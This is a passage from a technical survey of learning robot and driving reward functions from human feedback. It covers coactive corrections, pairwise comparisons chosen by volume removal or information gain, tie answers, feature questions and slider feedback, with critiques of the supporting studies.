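where x is the situation, y is the path, and φ and w are again the features and their weights. Of the features, 75 describe the path itself, such as how far the object tilts, how much it wobbles and how the arm bends. Others describe how close the object comes to its neighbours, depending on properties such as "sharp", "fragile" or "liquid". What the robot learns from moving water near a laptop can therefore also apply to other liquids and other electronic devices.

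Each round has four steps:

1. The robot generates a set of possible paths and scores them.
2. It proposes the path with the highest score.
3. The user accepts this path or supplies a better one.
4. The robot adds the features of the user's path to its weights and subtracts the features of its own.

In symbols, if y is the proposed path and ȳ is the user's, the last step is

w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

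Suppose the robot has to move a knife past a person, and it scores each path on only two features, distance from the person and length, both in metres. It starts with a weight of 0 on distance and −0.5 on length, so it ranks paths only by length, shortest first.

| Path | Distance from person | Length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.02 |
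| Wide | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.80 | 0.04 |

The robot proposes the direct path, and the user clicks on the middle one. The difference in features is (0.6 − 0.2, 1.3 − 1.0), or (0.4, 0.3), so the new weights are 0.4 and −0.2. The wide path now has the highest score, so the robot will propose it next, although the user may never have watched it.

One correction is enough if the user wants the knife as far away as possible, but it overshoots if the user wants the middle path. When the user clicks on the middle path again, the weights change too much in the opposite direction and the robot returns to the direct path. It takes eight corrections in all before the middle path scores highest. The size of each weight change depends only on how much the features of the two paths differ, not on how much better the user's path is.

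### What the theory guarantees

Jain and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how far the proposed paths fall short of the best ones, averaged over T rounds:

regret = (1/T) Σ [s\*(best path) − s\*(proposed path)].

Here s\* is the user's own score, which the robot never observes. The guarantee assumes that each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposed path and the best one:

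s\*(correction) − s\*(proposal) ≥ α [s\*(best path) − s\*(proposal)] − ξ.

If the proposal is worth 4 to the user and the best path is worth 10, a correction worth 5.5 closes a quarter of the gap. The slack ξ is the amount by which a correction falls short of the required improvement. Under this assumption,

regret ≤ 2C‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξ,

where C is the greatest possible length of the feature vector φ, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the vector of weights that describes the user's preferences. If the slack is always zero, the limit on regret halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Users don't have to improve the path every time, as long as they do so on average. But if their corrections keep falling short, the second term doesn't shrink.

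The proof relies on the robot always proposing the path it scores highest. The user's path can't score higher under the current weights, so the update never has a positive dot product with them, and the length of the weight vector after T rounds is at most 2C√T. Each update also increases w · w\* by the amount the correction improved the path, according to the user. This dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the improvements add up to at most 2C√T‖w\*‖. The average improvement must therefore shrink as T grows, and since each correction closes at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, the average gap must shrink too.

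Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no method can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even if every correction is perfect. Slight improvements achieve the same rate as perfect demonstrations, but with a larger constant. If each correction closes only a tenth of the gap, the limit is ten times as high, and it takes a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same level. In their simulated searches, the actual difference was much smaller than tenfold, probably because many corrections were better than the assumption required.

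The theory also assumes that a weighted sum of the robot's features can represent what the user wants. It provides little information about the first few corrections, which matter most to someone training a robot at a checkout.

### Tests on rated paths

Jain and colleagues designed their method so that users wouldn't have to give scores. To test it, they had an expert rate 1,300 paths from 1 to 5 across 16 grocery tasks. They used these ratings to evaluate the paths the method ranked highest, not to train it.

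*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) added 35 household tasks, with 2,100 rated paths, for another two-armed robot, the PR2. Each figure below is the rating of a method's top path divided by the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
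| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learning that treats each correction as the best path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Learning that treats each correction as an improvement | 0.89 | 0.85 |

How well the two learning methods work depends on how an engineer interprets a correction. If the engineer treats each correction as the best possible path, later corrections contradict earlier ones and the errors accumulate. The hand-written preferences could keep a vase upright, but in grocery tasks involving danger to people they scored 0.33, hardly better than the 0.31 of the planner that only avoids collisions.

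The researchers also trained a Ranking SVM on the expert's ratings of paths from other tasks. On a new task, it did better than their method at first, but their method overtook it after about five corrections. This is the study's closest test of ratings against comparisons, but it isn't a fair one because the Ranking SVM received no feedback on the new task.

The robot learned faster when users chose among its five highest-scoring paths than when they chose among five random ones. The value of a comparison therefore depends on how the options are picked. In the driving research that followed, the system picks both of the options that the user compares.

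### Five users and ten tasks

Five undergraduates who weren't involved in the research then trained Baxter. Each worked through ten tasks of increasing difficulty, giving feedback on each task until satisfied with the top-ranked path. On average, they re-ranked the paths about three times per task, moved the arm twice, and took 5.5 minutes. The slowest user averaged 7.8 minutes and the fastest 4.6.

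Jain and colleagues conjecture that re-ranking is easier than moving the arm, because people did it more often. But people may also have needed to re-rank more often because each click achieved less. People moved the arm more on difficult tasks, where they wanted to fix a particular point on the path. The study didn't time the two kinds of feedback separately.

Afterwards, the users rated the final paths from 1 to 5. They gave their own paths an average of 3.8 and other people's about 3.6, and two of the five users rated other people's paths higher than their own. The paper reports an average difference of 0.6, but that is the average size of the difference, regardless of which set each user preferred. There is little sign that the users taught Baxter their personal tastes rather than common sense about knives and eggs.

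One user, who like the others had trained the robot until satisfied, gave their own paths an average rating of only 3.0. People may stop correcting a path because they see no easy improvement but still think it mediocre, which a rating can reveal and a comparison can't.

These ratings came after the training and weren't used to train a robot, so the study can't show whether scoring paths would have been slower, harder or less effective for teaching Baxter. The users also didn't demonstrate complete paths, so the study didn't test the plausible claim that improving a path is easier than demonstrating one.

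### Corrections and clicks

Joachims had to infer which search results people had seen and rejected. Baxter's users knew they were giving feedback, and anyone who re-ranked paths had watched both paths in the comparison. Their preferences take less guesswork to interpret than clicks do, but giving them takes minutes of attention.

Clicks can also produce the slight improvements that coactive learning requires. Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students in the eye-tracking study, some of whom had seen deliberately worsened results. For each question, they took the first list of results and put the links the student had clicked at the top. According to human judges' rankings, the new list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the list hadn't changed. The robot study has no comparable figure for how often a deliberate correction improved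 the movement.

Like preferences from clicks, these corrections always contradict the system's ranking. But Baxter is less likely to learn simply to reverse its rankings, because a user who sees a bad path at the top can correct it in the next round, and accepting a path leaves the weights unchanged.

### Later work on corrections

Members of the same group soon went back to asking for a kind of rating. For *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) wanted feedback on robots moving around 122 simulated bedrooms and living rooms, and found coactive feedback too slow to collect on that scale. They instead asked people on the internet to watch short videos and label parts of each path as bad, neutral or good. At its best, the resulting model put 27% of pairs of paths in the wrong order in bedrooms and 17% in living rooms, compared with about a third in both for the 2013 method. But the 2013 method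 had learned from fewer rooms and used a different model, so the result shows the benefit of easily collected data more than the benefit of labels over comparisons.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, let people push a robot arm while it carried a cup, and the arm immediately changed the rest of its path. Their update is the same as the coactive one when the person corrects a single point. But a push can change more than the person intended, and a preference for one path over another doesn't specify which of their differences matter. For example, someone who pushes the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup, and the robot then learns that tilting is good.

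Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the feature that a push had changed most. In a study with 12 people, this worked better when both the height and the tilt were wrong at the start. When only the height was wrong, it protected the tilt but learned the height less accurately. The researchers told participants which movement to teach, so the study measured how well people can convey a given goal, not what they prefer.

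Corrections also can't teach a robot about something it has no feature for, as *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out about the coactive method. If the robot doesn't measure tilt, repeated pushes won't teach it to keep a cup upright.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person can correct the robot by moving things in its surroundings instead of moving the robot itself. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to text. It treats a user's edited version of a language model's draft as better than the draft, though not necessarily ideal.

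The timing of a person's correction can also provide comparisons. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections to a robot arm by 120 people. The method treats the corrected movement as better than the one it replaced. It also assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before the person intervened, so each moment was better than the next. A Thurstone-style model turns these comparisons into values.

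Comparisons from before the intervention were best for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of about a second. Comparisons from after the intervention worked well for inferring the task's goal. A model that combined both did well on each test, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce how often people have to correct it.

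## Learning a reward function for driving from pairs of simulated drives

Baxter's users had to find an improvement themselves, even if that only meant picking a better path from a list. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people only to say which of two short simulated drives was better. Their system creates both drives to learn as much as possible from the answer, so neither has to be good.

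Sadigh and colleagues wanted to avoid two difficulties. People find it hard to demonstrate some movements, such as those of a robot arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and to say how much numerical reward an action or a trajectory should get. Sadigh's doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), which covers the same research, adds another objection to demonstrations. Drivers can show a car how they drive, but not how they want it to drive.

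### Do drivers want a copy of themselves?

The evidence for this objection comes from *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which Dragan also co-wrote and which was first presented in 2017. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. They later returned as passengers and experienced four driving styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. To stop participants recognising their own driving, the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the manoeuvres and smoothed some of the wobbles.

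The passengers rode through four tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slows down. For each task, they rated every driving style on a seven-point scale by how much they would want it for everyday use. Nine of the 15 passengers preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. On average, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the passenger's own.

The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one task people preferred a style that was on average more aggressive than their own. Several of them had driven more cautiously in that task than the "defensive" car but still preferred that car.

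Participants were also poor at recognising their own driving style. On each task, between 7 and 10 of the 15 picked the wrong style as the closest to their own, compared with about 11 expected from random guessing. One participant said their own recorded driving "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". Yet on each task, 12 to 14 of the 15 preferred the style they believed was theirs.

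Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But participants said which drive they liked best and which they thought was their own in the same interview, so some may have claimed the drive they liked best as their own.

The study had only fifteen participants, all students, and its main statistical test treats their answers on different tasks as independent. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the car brake. Six participants gave their own style the top rating, alone or tied, on all four tasks. The other nine rated another style higher on at least one task, so a perfect copy of their own driving would not have been their first choice there. Making every copy a little more cautious wouldn't solve this, because the gap between people's own style and their preferred one changed from task to task.

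### What one answer says about the weights

If demonstrations can't be trusted, the system has to find out what passengers want another way. Like Baxter, Sadigh's simulated car scores each trajectory with a weighted sum of features, added up over the drive. The five features measure how close the car comes to the edge of the road, how well it keeps to its lane, how far its speed is from the limit, whether it points along the road, and how close it gets to another car.

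The engineer writes the formulas for the features, and the passenger's answers determine only the weights. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer for any set of weights, using the reward as the utility.

Baxter kept one set of weights and changed it after each correction. Sadigh's system instead keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, w, and updates all of these probabilities after each answer by Bayes' rule:

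new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(answer given w).

At the start, every weight vector of length at most 1 is equally likely. Sadigh justifies the limit by noting that the scale of the weights doesn't affect which drive is better. But in the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the weights makes the passenger's choices more predictable, so the limit also caps how consistent those choices can be in the model.

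Suppose there are only two features, speed and distance to other cars, and four possible sets of weights, each with a probability of 25%. Drive A is fast but stays close to other cars, scoring 3 for speed and 1 for distance. The passenger picks drive B, which scores 1 for speed and 3 for distance.

The system then pairs B with a new drive, C, which is as fast as A but scores 2 for distance. This time the passenger picks the faster drive, C. The table shows how the two answers change the probabilities, rounded to whole percentages.

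| Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Chance of picking B over A | Probability after first answer | Chance of picking C over B | Probability after second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 12% | 6% | 88% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 73% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 88% | 44% | 27% | 24% |

The first answer makes it less likely that speed matters more to the passenger than distance. The probability falls most for a passenger who cares only about speed, because such a passenger would almost certainly have picked A. The second answer lowers the probability of any weights that value distance more than twice as much as speed. Only the third set of weights fits both answers, and it now has the highest probability, 36%. The other three remain possible because the passenger may have made a mistake.

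### Volume removal

The pair B and C was a good choice for the second question because the predicted probability of each answer was about 50%. If the system had shown A and B again, the predicted probability of the passenger picking B would have been 65%, and the answer would have provided fairly little information.

Sadigh's rule for choosing such pairs is volume removal. Picture all the possible weights as a solid ball whose density at each point is the probability of those weights. An answer thins the ball wherever the weights made that answer unlikely, and the amount that disappears is the volume removed. The system doesn't know which answer it will get, so it looks for the pair that removes the most volume even if the less helpful answer comes back. It maximizes the smaller of

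E[1 − P(A over B)] and E[1 − P(B over A)],

where E is the average over the current probabilities of the weights. The first quantity is the volume that disappears if the passenger picks A, and it equals the probability that the passenger will pick B. The rule therefore amounts to asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict.

However, an answer can be hard to predict without being informative. If the two drives are identical, every set of weights gives each answer a 50% chance, so the rule would give a perfect score to a question from which the system learns nothing. Later query rules address this weakness.

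The system averages over the ball by sampling weights from it. Sadigh speeds this up by replacing the Bradley–Terry probability in the update with a simpler function. Weights that give the chosen drive a reward at least as high as the other drive's keep their full probability, while weights that give it a lower reward lose more probability the larger the difference. Comparing two identical drives therefore removes no volume.

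Sadigh also proved a bound for the original rule, which picks each question without planning further ahead. The rule needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that strategy removes. For example, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so thirty questions chosen by the rule remove at least 95% of the volume that the best strategy removes with ten.

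This holds only on average, and only if people make mistakes as the model predicts and the computer always finds the best pair. Sadigh acknowledges that the search and the sampling are both approximate, so the working system has no strict guarantee. Even the best strategy might remove very little volume if no feasible pair of drives is informative.

### Creating a pair of drives

Baxter's users and the web-page assessors chose among options that a planner or a search engine had already produced. Sadigh's system has no existing options to draw on, so it has to generate two drives that a car could really make and that differ in the right features.

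Both drives in a pair start from the same position, and the other car behaves the same way in both. The system chooses this shared situation and a separate sequence of controls for the passenger's car in each drive. It calculates the drives from these controls with a model of how cars move, so the car can't jump sideways or stop instantly. It then adjusts the starting position and the controls step by step, in whichever direction increases the volume removed. This search can get stuck on a pair that is better than any slight variation of it but not the best overall.

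Because the system creates its own situations, it can collect preferences about events too rare to appear often in recordings of ordinary driving. Sadigh gives the example of a driver who has to choose between two bad outcomes.

But a drive that obeys the laws of motion can still be absurd. Katz, Maleki and colleagues show an example in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, from a pair that a later query rule produced for a similar driving simulator. In one drive, the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and drives backwards. The passenger's answer reveals something about how they weigh collisions against staying on the road, but it may help little with the choices the car will face on an ordinary trip.

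Katz and colleagues instead drew two sets of weights from those that were still likely and showed the best drive for each. Their rule favoured weights that were probable and far apart. A plausible passenger might therefore want either drive, though the pair might be less informative.

### Tests with simulated users

Sadigh first tested the method on simulated users who answered every question according to known weights. After each answer, Sadigh measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true weights, on a scale where 0 is the starting level and 1 is a perfect match.

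One comparison method picked traffic situations at random, drew two sets of weights from the current probabilities, and showed the best drive for each set. Sadigh considered completely random drives too weak a comparison. Katz and colleagues later also showed the best drives for two sets of weights, but they used a rule to choose the sets. The other comparison method looked for informative questions, but only within a fixed sample.

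Sadigh's method came closer to the true weights than either alternative, and after 200 questions its estimates for all five features were near the true values. The differences were highly significant, with t-statistics of 122 against random situations and 35 against the fixed sample. These figures overstate the certainty of the result, because many of the 2,000 pairs of measurements presumably came from successive answers in the same run, which are not independent. The t-statistics also don't show how many questions the method would save in practice.

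In a further test, Sadigh let the methods choose any differences in features, without having to find drives that produced them. Choosing informative questions still helped, but searching beyond the fixed sample no longer did. With only five features, a sample can cover most of the useful differences. Creating new drives had helped because a car can move in many more ways than a sample can cover.

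### Ten questions per person

Real users answered only ten questions each to determine five weights. No question is guaranteed to remove more than half of the remaining volume. If all ten removed exactly half, about a thousandth of the ball would be left. A five-dimensional ball of that volume has a quarter of the original radius, so considerable uncertainty about each weight would remain.

However, Sadigh started all these users from the same reference distribution, which already favoured some sets of weights over others, and their answers then adjusted it.

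An experimenter can't look up a real person's true weights, so Sadigh asked the users to rate, on a seven-point scale, the best drive according to their learned weights, the best drive after a slight change to those weights, and the best drive after a large change. The large change was a basic check that the learned weights were better than very different ones, while the slight change tested whether they were the best among similar weights.

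Users preferred the drives from their learned weights, so people can use the system and end up with a car they find reasonable, which was the purpose of the study. The study didn't measure how much their ten answers contributed, because nobody rated a drive based on the reference distribution alone. If the reference weights were already good, changing them would make the drives worse whether or not the user had taught the system anything.

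### Why everyone got a similar car

Most users ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that people can use the method to personalize a car. Sadigh acknowledges this and attributes it to the limited features and the simulator.

The features leave little room for personal taste. The speed feature is the squared difference between the car's speed and the limit. A negative weight makes the limit the ideal speed, and a positive weight rewards the car for being as far from the limit as possible. On an empty, straight road, no weight makes five miles an hour below the limit the best choice, so the system can't learn that a cautious passenger prefers that speed, however many questions they answer. There is also no feature for how early the car brakes, which Basu and colleagues used, among other things, to tell defensive drivers from aggressive ones.

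The shared starting point could have had the same effect, because ten answers may not move five weights far from a strong reference distribution, even if the features are perfect. An experimenter could separate these explanations by starting some users from the reference distribution and others from scratch, or by asking many more questions.

Katz and colleagues addressed the problem of the features. They asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each, using four hand-written features similar to Sadigh's. For each driver, they then trained a small neural network to produce a fifth feature that would help explain the answers. The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car.

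The drivers also compared 75 further pairs, which the researchers kept for testing. Adding the learned feature improved the predictions of these answers by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers, so the hand-written features had missed things that mattered to people. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best.

Katz and colleagues also report that the learned features produced a distinct result for each driver. This is weaker evidence of personal taste, because networks that start from random values can turn out differently even when they learn from similar answers. The better predictions might also come from something all the drivers shared, such as a dislike of the car pointing even slightly away from the road ahead. Researchers could check this by using one driver's learned feature to predict another driver's answers. If the predictions were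 just as good, the network would have improved the description of driving in general without capturing individual differences.

Another possibility is that people really agree about much of driving. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) found that users' weights varied widely for staying in the centre of the lane and for distance from the edge of the road, but were very similar for speed and avoiding collisions. Unlike Sadigh's questions, each of Basu's involved several comparisons in sequence, so the study isn't a direct replication. But it suggests that similar weights don't always mean the method has failed.

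### Did anyone measure the difficulty of scoring?

Sadigh's study didn't test its assumption that scoring is difficult. All the users taught the car by comparing drives, and the study didn't measure whether comparisons were faster, more consistent or less tiring than scores. Sadigh states in the thesis that assigning precise numeric rewards to a robot's actions is difficult, but cites no source. The experiments support choosing the pairs carefully, but they don't show that comparisons work better than scores, since every method in the simulations used comparisons.

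Sadigh and colleagues say they built on work in label ranking, in which a program learns to order a fixed set of options for each new case, such as ranking learning algorithms by how well they suit a dataset. Among other works on preference learning, Sadigh's thesis cites a report by Brinker, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2007), who found that their pairwise method needed less computation than a rival method. That result has no bearing on how hard it is for people to give scores.

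In the journal version of the report, *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues do discuss people. They write that it "has already been noted" that utility scores are difficult to elicit. They add that even a single user's scores are hard to keep on a consistent scale, and that different users may not share a scale at all. They cite the earlier *Learning to Order Things* for the last claim, but don't report a measurement of their own in this passage.

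Hüllermeier and colleagues also argue that it is typically easier to learn a separate rule for each pair of options. This claim is about the program's task, not the person's. Sadigh's system instead learns one reward function that scores every drive, which is closer to the methods that Hüllermeier and colleagues were competing against. It resembles their work mainly in the kind of data it learns from.

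The claim that scoring is difficult is also ambiguous. Supplying the reward function's values directly would be hard, because the numbers would have to stay consistent across every drive and the gaps between them would have to be meaningful. But Sadigh's example of the alternative to comparison is to "rate the safety of this driving maneuver from 1 to 10". People can do this roughly, and a learning system could allow for noise in their ratings just as it allows for mistaken choices.

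Both driving studies relied on numeric ratings. Sadigh's users rated their finished cars on a seven-point scale, and so did the passengers in Basu and colleagues' study. Those passengers had experienced all four driving styles before they rated them, which probably made rating easier, and Basu and colleagues mainly needed to know which style passengers liked most. But if people couldn't give useful ratings of a drive at all, there would be little reason to believe the study's finding that they prefer a car that drives more defensively than they do.

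## Easier questions, sliders and scores in later driving research

Sadigh's users answered only ten questions each, so every wasted question mattered. Volume removal can waste questions because it picks the pair of drives whose comparison is hardest to predict, and a choice may be hard to predict only because the user can't tell the drives apart. Even when the user clearly prefers one drive, the choice provides at most one bit of information.

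### Pairs that are too alike

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that no pair does better under volume removal than two identical drives. Their version of the rule averages over the two possible answers. If p is the predicted chance that the passenger picks drive A, the expected volume removed is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

which peaks at 0.5 when p is 50%, even if the passenger has a strong preference that the system doesn't know yet and isn't guessing at all. According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal had worked in earlier studies only because the computer's search tended to get stuck on some other pair before it reached an identical one.

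Nearly identical pairs are also a problem. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal favours comparing 4.9 with 5.1, because the answer would split the range in half, but few people could tell the two speeds apart.

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the pair with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(p) − average of H(p_w).

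Here p_w is the chance that a passenger with weights w picks drive A, and p is the average of p_w over the weights that are still possible. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty of a choice in bits, which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain choice. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the passenger's uncertainty. In a good pair, the system can't predict the choice but the passenger would find it obvious.

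Suppose a passenger is equally likely to care mainly about speed or mainly about distance from other cars. The table compares four possible questions.

| Drives A and B | Passenger who values speed picks A | Passenger who values distance picks A | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A is slightly faster and closer | 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
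| A is much faster and closer | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| B crashes | 99% | 99% | 0.02 | 0 bits |

Volume removal rates the first three pairs equally, although only the third is worth asking a passenger about. The last pair is very easy to judge, but both rules reject it because the system can already predict the answer.

Information gain takes no more computation than volume removal and has a similar theoretical guarantee. But it relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a choice is hard only when the two options have similar rewards. A passenger might also find it hard to choose because two drives differ in six ways at once.

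### What people found easier

To test the two rules, Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people compare simulated drives and the throws of a simulated robot, and 12 people compare the movements of a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

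People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the driving and throwing tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those two tasks, they watched the best trajectory according to each set of learned weights, and significantly preferred the one based on weights learned from information-gain questions. Participants had ranked the features in plain language beforehand to help them answer consistently, so ordinary passengers might have less settled preferences.

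Participants in the study didn't score single drives, but the result still complicates the claim that comparing is easier than scoring, because how hard it is to compare two drives depends so much on the pair. An experimenter who used volume removal to choose the pairs could make comparing look harder than it needs to be.

### Letting people answer "about equal"

Some pairs will still look the same to the passenger, so Bıyık and colleagues also modelled a third answer, "about equal". Their formula adds a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can notice:

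P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + u_B − u_A)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B),

where P(B) has the same form as P(A) with the two utilities swapped. When δ is zero, nobody answers "about equal" and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. With δ at 1, a passenger who values both drives equally answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each drive 27% of the time. If A is better by 2, the passenger picks A 73% of the time, answers "about equal" 22% of the time, and wrongly picks B 5% of the time. Without the third answer, the passenger would wrongly pick B 12% of the time.

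In simulations of four tasks, the tie option reduced wrong answers, and choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, with or without that option. However, the simulated users followed this formula exactly, and the real participants had no tie option. Hui and Berberich's study of crowd workers is better evidence of how people use one. The workers picked the wrong page less often when they could declare a tie, but they disagreed about how large a difference had to be to count, so δ in the formula would vary from worker to worker.

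Engineers can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. They score each question by subtracting a penalty from its expected information, and stop when every score is negative. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is the best stopping rule for a system that picks one question at a time by information gain. The engineer still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits of information a minute of the passenger's time is worth.

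### Asking which feature decided the choice

A choice between two drives provides at most one bit, however well the pair is chosen. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) got more information from each comparison by also asking the passenger which feature mattered most in the choice. With seven features to choose from, this second answer can provide up to 2.8 more bits.

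In their model, the chance that a passenger names feature f is proportional to

exp(β × w_f × |difference in f|),

where w_f is the feature's weight and β measures how reliably people identify the right feature. Suppose two drives differ by 3 in distance to other cars and by 1 in speed, and both features have a weight of 0.5. With β at 1, the passenger names distance 73% of the time. If the passenger names speed instead, despite the smaller difference, that is evidence that speed has a larger weight than distance.

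Basu and colleagues simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights. The system learned the weights faster with the second question than with comparisons alone, whether or not the users made mistakes.

In a pilot with a few real people, asking the second question also seemed to make answers to the first more reliable. The pilot's estimates imply that people choosing between drives whose rewards differed by 0.5 would pick the better one about 69% of the time with comparisons alone and 94% of the time when they also named a feature. Basu and colleagues suggest this may be because their system chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. But most participants also thought that naming the feature had helped them compare, and the pilot can't separate the two explanations.

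Ten students then trained a simulated car both ways, using 20 pairs for each method. They compared the resulting drives in ten test situations and chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. This method collected twice as many answers, so the result shows that it learns more from each pair, but not necessarily more per minute of the students' time. The students didn't seem to mind the extra work and rated the feature questions as useful.

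For one set of true weights in simulation, the probability that the system assigned to them after 40 questions rose from 0.012 to 0.016 when users could skip the second question by answering "I don't know". But when the system also predicted which questions users would skip and used those predictions to choose pairs, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, which they used to choose the questions, works badly with this kind of prediction.

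The method needs features that passengers can understand. It would be hard to use with a neural network whose internal features have no names.

### A slider between two drives

A passenger who can't say which feature decided their preference may still know whether it is strong or slight. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two trajectories with a slider between them. The middle meant no preference, and each end meant a strong preference for the trajectory on that side.

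In their model, the slider runs from −1 to 1, and a person without any noise would set it to

ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (αδ),

where r(P) and r(Q) are the rewards of the two trajectories. Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories the robot could show, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference at which the person pushes the slider all the way. If δ is 10 and α is 0.5, a difference of 2 puts the slider at 0.4, and any difference of 5 or more puts it at the end. The model then adds Gaussian noise and rounds the result to the nearest position on the slider.

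A slider answer can narrow down the weights much more than a choice can. Suppose drive B scores 2 points less than A for speed and 2 points more for distance. If the passenger picks B, the system learns only that distance has a larger weight than speed. If the passenger moves the slider 0.4 of the way towards B, and the end of the slider represents a difference of 2, then −2w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8, so the weight on distance is larger by exactly 0.4. Noise makes this less precise, and the system also has to estimate each person's α.

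A slider answer compares two drives rather than scoring each one, so a passenger's harshness affects both equally and cancels out, as in a plain comparison. The slider also has a fixed zero, while a 5 out of 10 may mean "good" to one passenger and "barely acceptable" to another. Passengers can still differ in how readily they push the slider to the end, which is why the model includes α. Like a plain comparison, the slider can't show whether both drives are excellent or both are terrible.

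### Did the slider help?

Wilde and colleagues tested driving only with simulated users, in an extended version of Sadigh's simulator with ten features. They compared the slider with a pairwise choice that allowed "about equal". When they used information gain to select the pairs, the match between learned and true weights after 20 questions was 0.77 with the choice and 0.86 with the slider, where 1 is perfect. The paper's results table gives slightly higher figures, 0.79 and 0.90.

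The slider hardly improved the drives. The best drive according to weights learned from choices already earned 97% of the highest possible reward, and the slider raised this to 100%. The simulated users were also less noisy than real people. Wilde and colleagues set the noise at 0.1 in the main simulations, but their pilot with three people suggested 0.35. With noise of 0.35, a passenger whose true answer is 0.4 would put the slider between about −0.3 and the far end 95% of the time. The slider still helped in simulations with noise of 0.3.

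They then asked people to train a robot arm to serve a drink, in two online studies with 18 and 14 participants. Each person answered ten questions in each format. The slider had 21 positions.

| Measure | Choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of ten further slider answers, random pairs | −51.2 | −36.2 |
| Log-likelihood of ten further slider answers, information-gain pairs | −46.0 | −28.8 |
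| Rating of the final movement, random pairs (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Rating of the final movement, information-gain pairs (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of answering, first study (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Ease of answering, second study (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The log-likelihood measures how well the learned weights predict a person's later answers, and a number closer to zero is better. With information-gain pairs, each later answer was about 5.6 times as probable under weights learned from the slider as under weights learned from choices. The later answers also came from a slider, which may have favored the slider weights. The slider still did better when Wilde and colleagues repeated the first study's test on a mixture of slider answers and choices.

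The differences in people's ratings of the final movements were not statistically significant. Ten questions of either kind may be enough for a robot to find a good way to serve a drink. The slider may matter more when the robot has to rank mediocre options.

People found choosing significantly easier than using the slider, and rated the two formats as about equally expressive. This fits the earlier finding that Carterette's assessors took longer when they could also call a page "definitely better". Comparing seems easy partly because people don't have to decide how much better one option is.

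### Scoring planned trajectories on real roads

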